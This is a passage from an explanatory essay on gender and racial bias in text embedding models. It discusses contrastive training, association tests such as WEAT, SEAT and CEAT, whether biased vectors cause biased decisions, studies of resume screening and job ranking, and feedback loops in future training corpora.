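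Language models compute a word's vector from its context, which reduces but does not eliminate the aggregation bias that comes from giving each spelling a single vector. Without more context, a model computes the same vector for "sick" in "That was a sick performance!" whether a teenager or an 85-year-old wrote it.

Developers pool the token vectors to get one vector for a passage. Some models average them, while others use only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, which has gathered information from the other tokens through attention.

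Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, traced how gender information moves through five models of both kinds. They ran each model on two versions of a document that differed in one gendered word, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which changed the document's relevance score. Influence on the score shifted from the gendered word to the start marker in the later layers of models that use the marker, while it stayed with the gendered word in models that average.

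Chen and colleagues conclude that the gender signal originates in the input vectors, because the effect was already present there, before the first layer. But if two texts differ in only one word, the difference has to enter through that word's input vector, so the result doesn't show which stage of training caused the model to score male and female versions differently.

### Training on pairs

Pooled vectors from an ordinary language model are a fairly poor guide to whether two sentences mean the same thing. In tests by Ono and colleagues, similarities between pooled vectors from the language model RoBERTa correlated at 0.65 with human judgements. A version of RoBERTa with contrastive training reached 0.85.

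Contrastive training uses pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for writing style, describes general-purpose embedding models such as Qwen3-Embedding, E5 and BGE as trained mainly on two kinds of data. One is search data, and the other is pairs of sentences with labels for whether the first implies the second. For a text q and its related text y⁺, the usual loss, as *Unified Work Embeddings* gives it, is

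L = −log( exp(sim(q, y⁺) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, y) / τ) )

The sum runs over all the candidate texts y in the batch, the group of pairs that the model processes together. The function sim measures the similarity of two vectors, and the constant τ controls how much the closest candidates dominate the sum. Suppose that τ is 0.1 and that a question has a similarity of 0.8 with the right passage and 0.7 and 0.3 with two others. The fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁷ + e³), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.32. Training lowers the loss by moving the question's vector towards the right passage and away from the others, mainly the one at 0.7. This is much like negative sampling in word2vec, with passages in place of words.

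The last stage of training can be small compared with the first. *Neurograf v1* (2026) presents a family of Romanian language models and turns two of them into embedding models by continuing to train the whole network on pairs of texts, most of them made from generated text. The paper warns that a model can match such pairs partly by their shared vocabulary and names, without capturing a deeper similarity in meaning.

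### Biases in the pairs and in the starting model

Suresh and Guttag's example of a manager who gives unfair ratings had no equivalent in GloVe or word2vec, because nobody labels a corpus. Training on pairs of texts does involve labels. Marking two texts as "related" is a measurement, so the function t in Suresh and Guttag's notation is again a separate step that can introduce errors. Shah and colleagues' label bias also applies. If the people who judge search results prefer pages about men for the query "how to become a CEO", the model can learn that preference even from a balanced set of pages. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that identified both biased human judgements and unbalanced training data as sources of gender bias in search models.

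Another model often annotates the training data. For *Unified Work Embeddings*, which matches job titles with skills, the developers collected 104,000 advertisements from an American job board and used a program to tag the skills in each. The resulting data had a representation bias, since "communication" occurred 16,000 times, while 862 skills from a European classification, including "harvest grapes" and "understand written Urdu", didn't occur at all. The developers then had the language model GPT-4o-mini write at least 20 job titles for every skill, which increased the data from 1.8 million to 3.3 million job and skill pairs. This helped with the shortage of rare skills, but it also added GPT-4o-mini's associations between jobs and skills to the training data. This is partly why the developers expected their model to show stereotypes.

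The loss can introduce labelling errors of its own, because it treats every unmarked pair in a batch as unrelated. If one pair links "communication" with "nurse" and another links it with "sales manager", the loss pushes "communication" away from "sales manager" when it processes the first pair. *Unified Work Embeddings* changes the loss so that a skill can have several correct partners.

They also started from an existing embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, which itself builds on a language model called MPNet. Each reuse passes on earlier choices of texts, pairs and settings, so the maker of an embedding model can inherit a bias, just as the employer who downloaded word vectors did.

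Developers who choose a base model by its benchmark results may not notice an inherited stereotype. *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (2024) points out that the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which then ranked models on 56 datasets, did not measure social bias. The similarity and analogy tests for word vectors did not measure it either.

### Tests for words in sentences

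WEAT needs one vector for each word, but a contextual model gives a word a different vector in each context. Chandler May and colleagues adapted WEAT as the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019). SEAT puts each word into a template sentence that is supposed to add no meaning of its own, then compares the sentences' vectors with the same formula as WEAT. *MABEL* (2022) gives the example "This is a [word]."

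The newer models of the time scored as less biased than older ones, but the results were hard to interpret because some scores changed with the wording in ways that made little sense. May and colleagues suggested that the templates were less neutral than they looked. Some templates are more common than others in ordinary text, and they may combine differently with different words. For example, "This is a nurse" is a normal way to introduce someone, but people have little reason to write "This is physics". The researchers also suspected that cosine similarity was unsuitable for these models.

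A tester also has to decide which vector represents the sentence. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), by Tan and Celis, lists three options: pooling all the tokens, taking the first, or taking the last. Tan and Celis also tested the vector of the individual word in its sentence. According to *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), they did this because the rest of the sentence might otherwise mask a bias.

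Guo and Caliskan's Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), from 2021, replaces templates with sentences that people wrote. As *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) describes it, the test takes each word's vector from a randomly chosen Reddit sentence, calculates an effect size, and by default repeats this 10,000 times. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) explains that this approximates a distribution of effect sizes, from which CEAT estimates the overall bias. The distribution can show how heavily an association depends on context. An average of 0.5 could mean that nearly every sample scored about 0.5, or that half scored 1.2 and half −0.2. However, the results also depend on the sentences used, and Reddit's writers aren't representative of people in general.

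### Why the layer matters

Each layer produces a different set of vectors, so a test has to use the vectors from one layer or combine those from several. In the models with a start marker, information about gender moves from the gendered word to the marker across the layers. A test on either token can therefore give different results in early and late layers.

Another problem with the upper layers is that nearly all their vectors point in similar directions. For example, the invented vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first number. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposites. If the first number is common to all words and only the second carries meaning, the original cosine is very misleading.

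Ono and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between 2,000 randomly chosen vectors from each model. It was 0.06 for word2vec, 0.82 for BERT's final layer and 0.997 for GPT-2's. In GPT-2, weapons seemed more pleasant than musical instruments, with an effect size of −0.87. After the researchers evened out the spread of the vectors, instruments seemed more pleasant, as expected, with an effect size of 1.05. The correction also raised the correlation between GPT-2's word similarities and human ratings from 0.26 to 0.62, which is independent evidence that it helped. Some of the low scores in early tests of contextual models may therefore have come from the geometry of the vectors.

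### Differences between current embedding models

In *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that popular models generally associated "nurse" and "homemaker" with women and "CEO" and "boss" with men, but differed on other occupations. *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, by Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, compared five commercial and open models on a much larger vocabulary, testing whether each of 100,000 frequent words lay closer to eight male or eight female terms. It did the same with lists of words for white and Black people.

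| Model | Male-leaning, top 100 words | Male-leaning, all 100,000 words | Closer to the white list than the Black list, all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 38% | 37% | 81% |
| BGE-M3 | 86% | 54% | 95% |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 79% | 67% | 85% |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 69% | 71% | 82% |
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 83% | 86% | 91% |

The differences between models are large, but these percentages are a poor measure of stereotyping because they depend on where zero lies. If half the words leaned 0.01 towards women and half leaned 0.01 towards men, moving the male terms 0.02 closer to every word would make all the words lean male, but the difference in lean between "nurse" and "engineer" would stay the same. Such a small shift is quite possible when most vectors point in similar directions.

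The race results also depend on the seed words, which ChatGPT generated. The white list includes "American", "British" and "European", while the Black list includes "Congolese" and "Haitian". The comparison is therefore partly between nationalities that appear often in English texts and ones that appear less often. Chuthamsatid and colleagues also gave the models single words, although developers train these models mainly on longer texts.

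*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* applies WEAT to the Gemma and Qwen3 embedding models, using 20 job advertisements that emphasised assertiveness and 20 that emphasised cooperation. Both models placed the first group closer to male terms than the second group. WEAT compares the two groups, so a uniform shift towards male terms wouldn't affect the score. Separate chat models rated the job applicants in the paper's main experiment, so the association can't directly explain those ratings.

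### Before and after contrastive training

Comparing a model with the model it was trained from comes closer to isolating the effect of one training stage. The scores published by Ono and colleagues allow this comparison for RoBERTa and a version trained further with SimCSE, a contrastive method from 2021, although they don't analyse the pair this way. They used the form of SimCSE that needs no annotators, which encodes the same sentence twice with small random changes and treats the results as a related pair. Annotation bias therefore can't explain a difference between the two models.

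| Association (WEAT effect size) | RoBERTa | With SimCSE | RoBERTa, corrected | With SimCSE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 1.07 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.44 | 1.61 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| Science with men, arts with women | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's with unpleasant ones | 1.17 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

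The corrected columns use vectors with an even spread. The association of names with race rose by about the same amount with and without the correction, so contrastive training may have strengthened it. The fall in the age association nearly disappeared after the correction, so it probably came from the geometry of the vectors. But the table covers only one pair of models, with 16 names per group in the race test, and nobody tested whether the changes were larger than chance would produce. In a similar comparison for BERT, the race score fell from 1.19 to 0.21 without the correction and rose from 0.31 to 0.43 with it. The two BERT versions also differed in whether they distinguish capital letters, which could affect the results for names.

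In *Unified Work Embeddings*, training on job data raised the SEAT score for associating engineering with men and arts with women from 1.160 to 1.570. The score for career and family rose only from 0.388 to 0.392, as expected if the job data caused the change. The finished model also compares texts token by token, while its base model compares pooled vectors, and this difference could have caused the rise. However, a variant that kept pooled vectors still scored 1.508, so the training is a more likely cause. *Unified Work Embeddings* calls the test preliminary. The base model had already had contrastive training, so the result concerns a second round of it.

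*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning a multilingual E5 model. Classification training teaches the model to label pairs as relevant or irrelevant, while distillation teaches it to copy the outputs of a "teacher" model. The main test used 99,000 biographies from 28 professions and measured the average similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession, treating lower similarity as more bias. The score was 0.776 for the original model, 0.764 after classification training (a difference that chance could explain) and 0.599 after distillation.

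An earlier version of the analysis treated every pairing of a man's and a woman's biography as a separate observation, although each biography appeared in thousands of pairs. With up to 290 million pairs per profession, a difference of 0.0046 looked overwhelmingly significant. Yadav corrected the error by comparing the 28 professions instead.

Even so, the large drop after distillation is weak evidence of gender bias, because the score also falls if all biographies become less alike, including those of two women. When Yadav centred the vectors or removed their main directions, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. The teacher was the same E5 model that the student started from, so the student already had the subtle information about gender that Yadav suggests distillation compresses and preserves. If the training copied only the gaps between the teacher's similarity scores,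 as one common form of distillation does, the overall level of similarity could fall.

Yadav relies partly on a second benchmark, StereoSet, where the preference for stereotyped sentences about professions rose from 0.002 to 0.013 after distillation, while the preference for those about race fell from 0.009 to about zero. The gender score was slightly higher after classification training (0.014) than after distillation (0.013), but only the distillation score was statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't show that classification training is harmless.

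Researchers can also change a bias deliberately by training a model further. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025) made 20 variants of an embedding model with different amounts of bias. Retraining only the last few layers was enough to reverse the original bias, and so was averaging the parameters of the retrained and original models. Some of the reversed models lost little accuracy on a question-answering test. As with hard debiasing, reversing the bias doesn't show where it came from.

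## From biased vectors to biased decisions

WEAT and similar tests measure intrinsic bias, which is bias in the vectors themselves. Extrinsic bias is bias in the output of an application that uses the vectors, such as a recruitment program that ranks women below equally qualified men. Only extrinsic bias can keep someone from getting a job, so the importance of a WEAT score depends largely on whether intrinsic bias leads to extrinsic bias.

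### One CV, step by step

Suppose an employer receives 500 CVs for an engineering job. A text embedding model turns each CV and the job description into a vector. A program then ranks the CVs by how similar their vectors are to the job description's and shows a recruiter the top of the list.

In an invented example, each text has two numbers, one for engineering content and one for how strongly the text leans male. The job description is (1, 0.2), because engineering words lean male. John's CV is (0.7, 0.1). Mary's is identical except for the name, which makes it (0.7, −0.1). Multiplying each CV's numbers by the matching numbers in the job description and adding the products gives John a score of 0.72 and Mary 0.68.

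The effect of this gap depends on the other candidates' scores and how the recruiter uses the ranking. If 30 other candidates score between 0.68 and 0.72, Mary ends up 31 places below John. If the recruiter reads every CV that scores above 0.6, the gap doesn't affect whether Mary's CV is read. The wording of the advertisement matters too. If the second number in the advertisement's vector were 0, both candidates would score 0.70, even if a WEAT showed that the same model associated engineering with men.

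The employer may also add a second model that learns from past hiring decisions how much weight to give each number. With weights of 1 and 0, gender has no effect. If earlier managers preferred men, the weights might be 1 and 0.5, and the scores would be 0.75 and 0.65. If they preferred women, the second weight could be negative, and Mary would come first. The second model can therefore preserve an association from the vectors in the ranking, remove it, or replace it with a different one.

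### Altering the vectors and testing the application

Researchers who debias embeddings usually assume that a lower WEAT score makes applications fairer. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and four colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

One of their applications worked out whom a pronoun refers to in English sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". They compared its performance on sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict one. The other application detected hate speech on Twitter, in English and Spanish. They compared its performance on tweets aimed at different groups, such as men and women. They measured precision (the share of the program's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that it detects).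 Low recall for a group lets abuse of that group through, while low precision leads to the removal of harmless posts.

They needed embeddings with many levels of bias, so they weakened and strengthened the bias in word2vec and fastText vectors. One method removed sentences from the corpus before training, such as "She was a talented housekeeper" to weaken a stereotype or "He was a talented housekeeper" to strengthen it. The other method, Attract-Repel, changed finished vectors, for example by moving "she" towards "analyst" and away from "housekeeper", or the reverse. They avoided methods that remove a gender direction because these leave clusters of stereotyped words in place. They then trained the applications on each altered embedding.

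| Application | Relationship between WEAT and the application's bias |
|---|---|
| Pronouns, English, word2vec | Moderate positive correlation |
| Pronouns, English, fastText | None |
| Hate speech, English, gender | None overall; for recall, positive after changing the vectors but negative after changing the corpus |
| Hate speech, Spanish, gender | No positive correlation; negative for precision with fastText |
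| Hate speech, Spanish, migrants | No consistent pattern |

Even with unaltered vectors, the choice of embedding algorithm could reverse an application's bias. With fastText, the English hate speech program's precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower, although both sets of vectors were trained on the same tweets. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise engineers to measure bias in the application instead of relying on WEAT.

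### When the two kinds of bias agree

The WEAT lists in that experiment covered career, mathematics, science, family and the arts, but the pronoun test was about occupations such as physician and secretary. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that this mismatch had hidden a real relationship. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings, taking the WEAT words from each application's own test data. The table gives the range of rank correlations across both algorithms and all performance measures.

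| Bias in the application | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

With matched words, WEAT predicted bias in the pronoun program very well. The correlation was as strong for fastText as for word2vec, so the earlier study probably found no correlation for fastText because of its word lists, not because fastText uses spelling. But the matched words also determined which associations the researchers altered. When they used the standard lists, they mostly changed words that have little to do with the occupations in the pronoun test, so the changes were less likely to affect the program's behaviour.

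Hate speech detection may differ from pronoun resolution because it depends less directly on pairs of words. To resolve a pronoun, a program has to choose whether "he" refers to "physician" or "secretary", which is close to what WEAT measures. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a program that detects hate speech has to use the rest of the sentence.

A strong correlation also doesn't mean that removing bias from the vectors removes it from the decisions. When the vectors had a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun program still did better on stereotyped sentences, by about 0.1 in F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The remaining bias must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the texts used to train the program to resolve pronouns.

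Whether bias in a language model leads to biased decisions seems to depend partly on how developers adapt the model. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) found a correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias, but attributed it mainly to bias in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned before. By contrast, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that in models given only instructions, bias in the original model can carry over to the task. This is plausible, since prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged.

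Combining two models can increase or reduce bias. In retrieval-augmented generation, an embedding model finds documents and a language model answers from them. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* tested one embedding model with six language models, all of which favoured men. Gender bias stayed about the same or grew in the combined systems, while political bias usually shrank. A combined system usually leaned the same way as the majority of its components, but the researchers could not predict whether two biases would add up or cancel out.

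### Recognising a surgeon from a biography

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) ran an early large test of a task close to recruitment. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the sentence that stated the occupation from each, and trained programs to predict the occupation from the rest. One program used only a list of the words in each biography. Another averaged the words' fastText vectors, and a third passed the same vectors through a neural network.

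Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The program with the word list recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised. A recruiter who used the program to find surgeons would see a smaller share of women than the profession contains.

The word-list program used no embedding, so its bias must have come from the biographies and the way it learned from them. In all three programs, women did worse relative to men in occupations with fewer women. The correlation was 0.85 for the word list, 0.86 for the averaged vectors and 0.82 for the network. These similar results suggest that the vectors did not cause most of the bias.

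The vectors did affect how the programs reacted to explicit gender words. When the researchers removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she", 5.5% of predictions changed with the word list and 12.2% with the averaged vectors. Only 4.6% changed with the neural network, which started from the same vectors, so the layers between the vectors and the prediction had apparently reduced the vectors' influence.

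Another test shows more directly that information about gender came from the embedding. The researchers trained the network on biographies without names or gendered pronouns, then gave it biographies that contained "she". The network paid even more attention to the word than a network that had seen it in training. It could only have learned about "she" from the word's position among the other vectors. (Attention weights show which words a network emphasises, but not how much its answer would change without them.)

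Deleting names and pronouns from the biographies narrowed but did not close the gaps between men and women, with little loss of accuracy. A program could still correctly predict the person's gender 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, using words such as "women", "husband" and "mother".

### Ranking CVs by the name at the top

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested the ranking procedure itself, using three embedding models based on the language model Mistral-7B. Wilson and Caliskan took 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and added a name to the top of each CV. The first name varied, but the surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. For each job description, they selected the 10% of CVs with the highest cosine similarity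 to it and tested whether one group of names appeared more often than another.

| Names compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White male and white female | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White female and Black female | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black female and Black male | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
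| White male and Black male | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of statistical tests, with one test for each combination of model and occupation. They don't mean that white applicants received 85.1% of the places. With this many CVs, even a small difference in selection can be statistically significant, so the table shows how consistent the preferences were but not how large they were.

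Black men fared worst, which neither the race result nor the gender result would have shown alone. The preferences also didn't follow occupational stereotypes. Female names did better in three tests, all with the same model, and one of those tests was for a category of engineers in which only 15.4% of American workers are women. If the models had simply applied an association between engineering and men, male names should have done better in that test. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat white and male as defaults in every occupation.

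However, the race result depended on how common the names were. In the main experiment, the white names were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text corpus as the Black male names, a ratio meant to reflect the populations' sizes. With equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. As in van Loon and colleagues' study of tweets, much of the apparent preference for white names may have been a preference for common ones.

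The names of equal frequency are more informative for finding the cause, but the original names are better for estimating the harm because they are closer to a real pool of applicants, in which Black applicants may well have rarer names. These applicants would lose out even if the model had learned no negative associations with them.

Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, shows why name-swapping tests need further controls to identify what caused a change in score. Kong used ColBERTv2, a search model that compares texts token by token, to match questions such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" with short profiles. Changing the name in a profile moved its score by 11.4% on average. Substituting invented strings moved it by 13.7%, and changing a number moved it by 1.5%. The scores may have changed because of unfamiliar spelling as well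 as race or gender. But the comparison used only five pairs of words for each kind of change, and spelling and ethnic origin are hard to separate in real names.

### Biased ratings and gendered grammar

In other recruitment programs, the bias comes from past decisions, and the embedding only makes it possible to apply them. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tests nine embedding models, from GloVe to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, in scoring programs trained on artificial CVs whose ratings deliberately included gender bias. The data set also has unbiased ratings, and the paper measures how many of the 100 best candidates by the unbiased ratings each program placed in its own top 100.

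| Biographies | Best men found | Best women found | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% to 98% | 35% to 47% | 97% to 99.5% |
| Names, pronouns and titles removed | 78% to 86% | 61% to 71% | 75% to 80% |

Nine very different embeddings produced much the same gap, which suggests that most of it came from the ratings. The vectors contributed by revealing who was a woman, and still did so to some extent after the obvious words were removed. An embedding with no stereotypes about jobs could still cause this harm if it distinguished men's CVs from women's. WEAT would not detect that risk, because it measures whether gender is associated with particular concepts.

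*ConFit v2* (2025) describes a related problem in a model that matches CVs with jobs. Men had written 72% of the CVs in its training data. Adding gender information to that data widened the gender gap in its rankings by 6% to 10%, depending on the training method.

The language of the CV can matter more than the choice of embedding model. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) generated 4,019 freelancer profiles in five languages and rewrote 669 of them with the grammar of the other gender. They then used 11 embedding models to rank both versions for the same projects.

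In English and Dutch, the two versions ended up less than half a place apart on average. In French, Spanish and German, they were often more than 100 places apart. The largest gap was for the base E5 model in French, where the versions were 525 places apart on average and the masculine one almost always ranked higher. When at least one version reached the top ten, both did only 20% of the time. Most of the large shifts happened far down the list, where few recruiters would look.

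The English results also show that a consistent preference isn't necessarily important. The same E5 model almost always ranked the masculine version higher when the two English versions differed in rank, but the average difference was less than half a place. A measure of direction alone would give the model's English and French results the same score. WEAT's effect size has a similar weakness.

### Chatbots as recruiters and evidence from real applicants

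Many recent hiring experiments ask a language model to judge a CV in words, without comparing vectors directly. Their results often contradict what older embeddings would suggest. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models, and only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. Ten of the others favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 percentage points, and two showed no significant difference. The paper suggests that later training intended to make the models safer and more helpful caused the shift. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* also reports that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with the same qualifications.

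An average can hide biases in opposite directions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), researchers tested six language models on 98 occupations and found an average gender gap close to zero. Yet women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

The same problem arises with real applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues) analysed 4 million applications to 156 employers that used one vendor's algorithms. It found that 25.87% of applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the algorithm's results met the American legal standard for adverse impact on their group. Earlier studies had missed this because they combined all the positions. The results show that automated hiring can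 disadvantage real people, but they aren't evidence about embeddings of CVs, because the algorithms scored assessments from a company called pymetrics (General, 2026, *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*).

### Deployment bias without an intended use

Deployment bias requires a mismatch between a model's purpose and its use. Such a mismatch is hard to establish for an embedding because its makers usually offer it for any task that involves text. The three models in Wilson and Caliskan's experiment were built partly for retrieval, which includes finding the CVs that best match a job description, so the experiment used them for an intended purpose.

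If we instead counted every use that the makers haven't tested, we would include almost everything people do with a downloaded embedding, harmless or not. General tests are also a poor guide to particular uses. In the experiment by Jouanneau and colleagues, the model that ranked freelancers best for detailed project descriptions scored six to seven points lower on a general benchmark than two of the other models.

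The employer's purpose seems more useful to look at, because it is specific even when the maker's isn't. An employer knows the occupations, the languages and roughly who applies, and can test the whole program under those conditions. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach by classifying recruitment as a high-risk use, whatever model a program contains.

Friedman and Nissenbaum's emergent bias is easier to apply, since it requires only that the circumstances of use no longer match the design. Suppose a company tests the E5 model on English CVs, finds no problem, and then opens an office in Paris. French applicants who use feminine job titles would now rank lower, although the vectors are the same. Time could have a similar effect. If a first name was rare when researchers collected the corpus but is common among applicants 20 years later, a model that favours names frequent in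 the corpus would put applicants with that name at a disadvantage.

### When models write the next corpus

A biased application can also change the data that later applications learn from. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated this for hiring, using the people their program recognised as the next pool of candidates. Gender imbalances grew over ten rounds. At the program's recognition rates for surgeons, the share of women would fall from 14.6% to 11.6% after one round and to about 9% after two. This loop changes who has a job, but a biased application would affect later embeddings only by changing the text they are trained on.

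Evidence supports some steps of that loop. In the experiment that Bot Mutiny describes, language models wrote 35,280 CVs for imaginary men and women. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a program could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* found that two recruitment platforms gave generic AI-written CVs higher scores than human-written ones, which gives applicants a reason to submit such text. Neither investigation followed the text into a new corpus and a new set of vectors, and most CVs are never published. It is a conjecture that these steps combine to strengthen the bias in later embeddings.

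A simple formula shows what the conjecture depends on. Let b be the gender imbalance in the current corpus and h the imbalance in what people write themselves. If a model multiplies the imbalance by a, and its output makes up a share p of the next corpus, then

b_next = (1 − p) h + p a b

In Thaler and colleagues' figures, the distance from an even gender split is 25 points in the corpus and 35 in the output, so a is 1.4. If a fifth of each new corpus came from the model (an invented share), the distance would first rise to 27 points and then level off just below 28, because the text written by people would stay at 25. The distance would keep growing to the end of the scale only if the model wrote more than about 71% of each new corpus.

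The loop could also work in the other direction. If stories with as many female workers as those in Gadhia and colleagues' study entered a corpus in large numbers, they would weaken many associations between occupations and men, and might reverse some. The formula also assumes that h is constant, which would be wrong if people began to write more like the models whose text they read.
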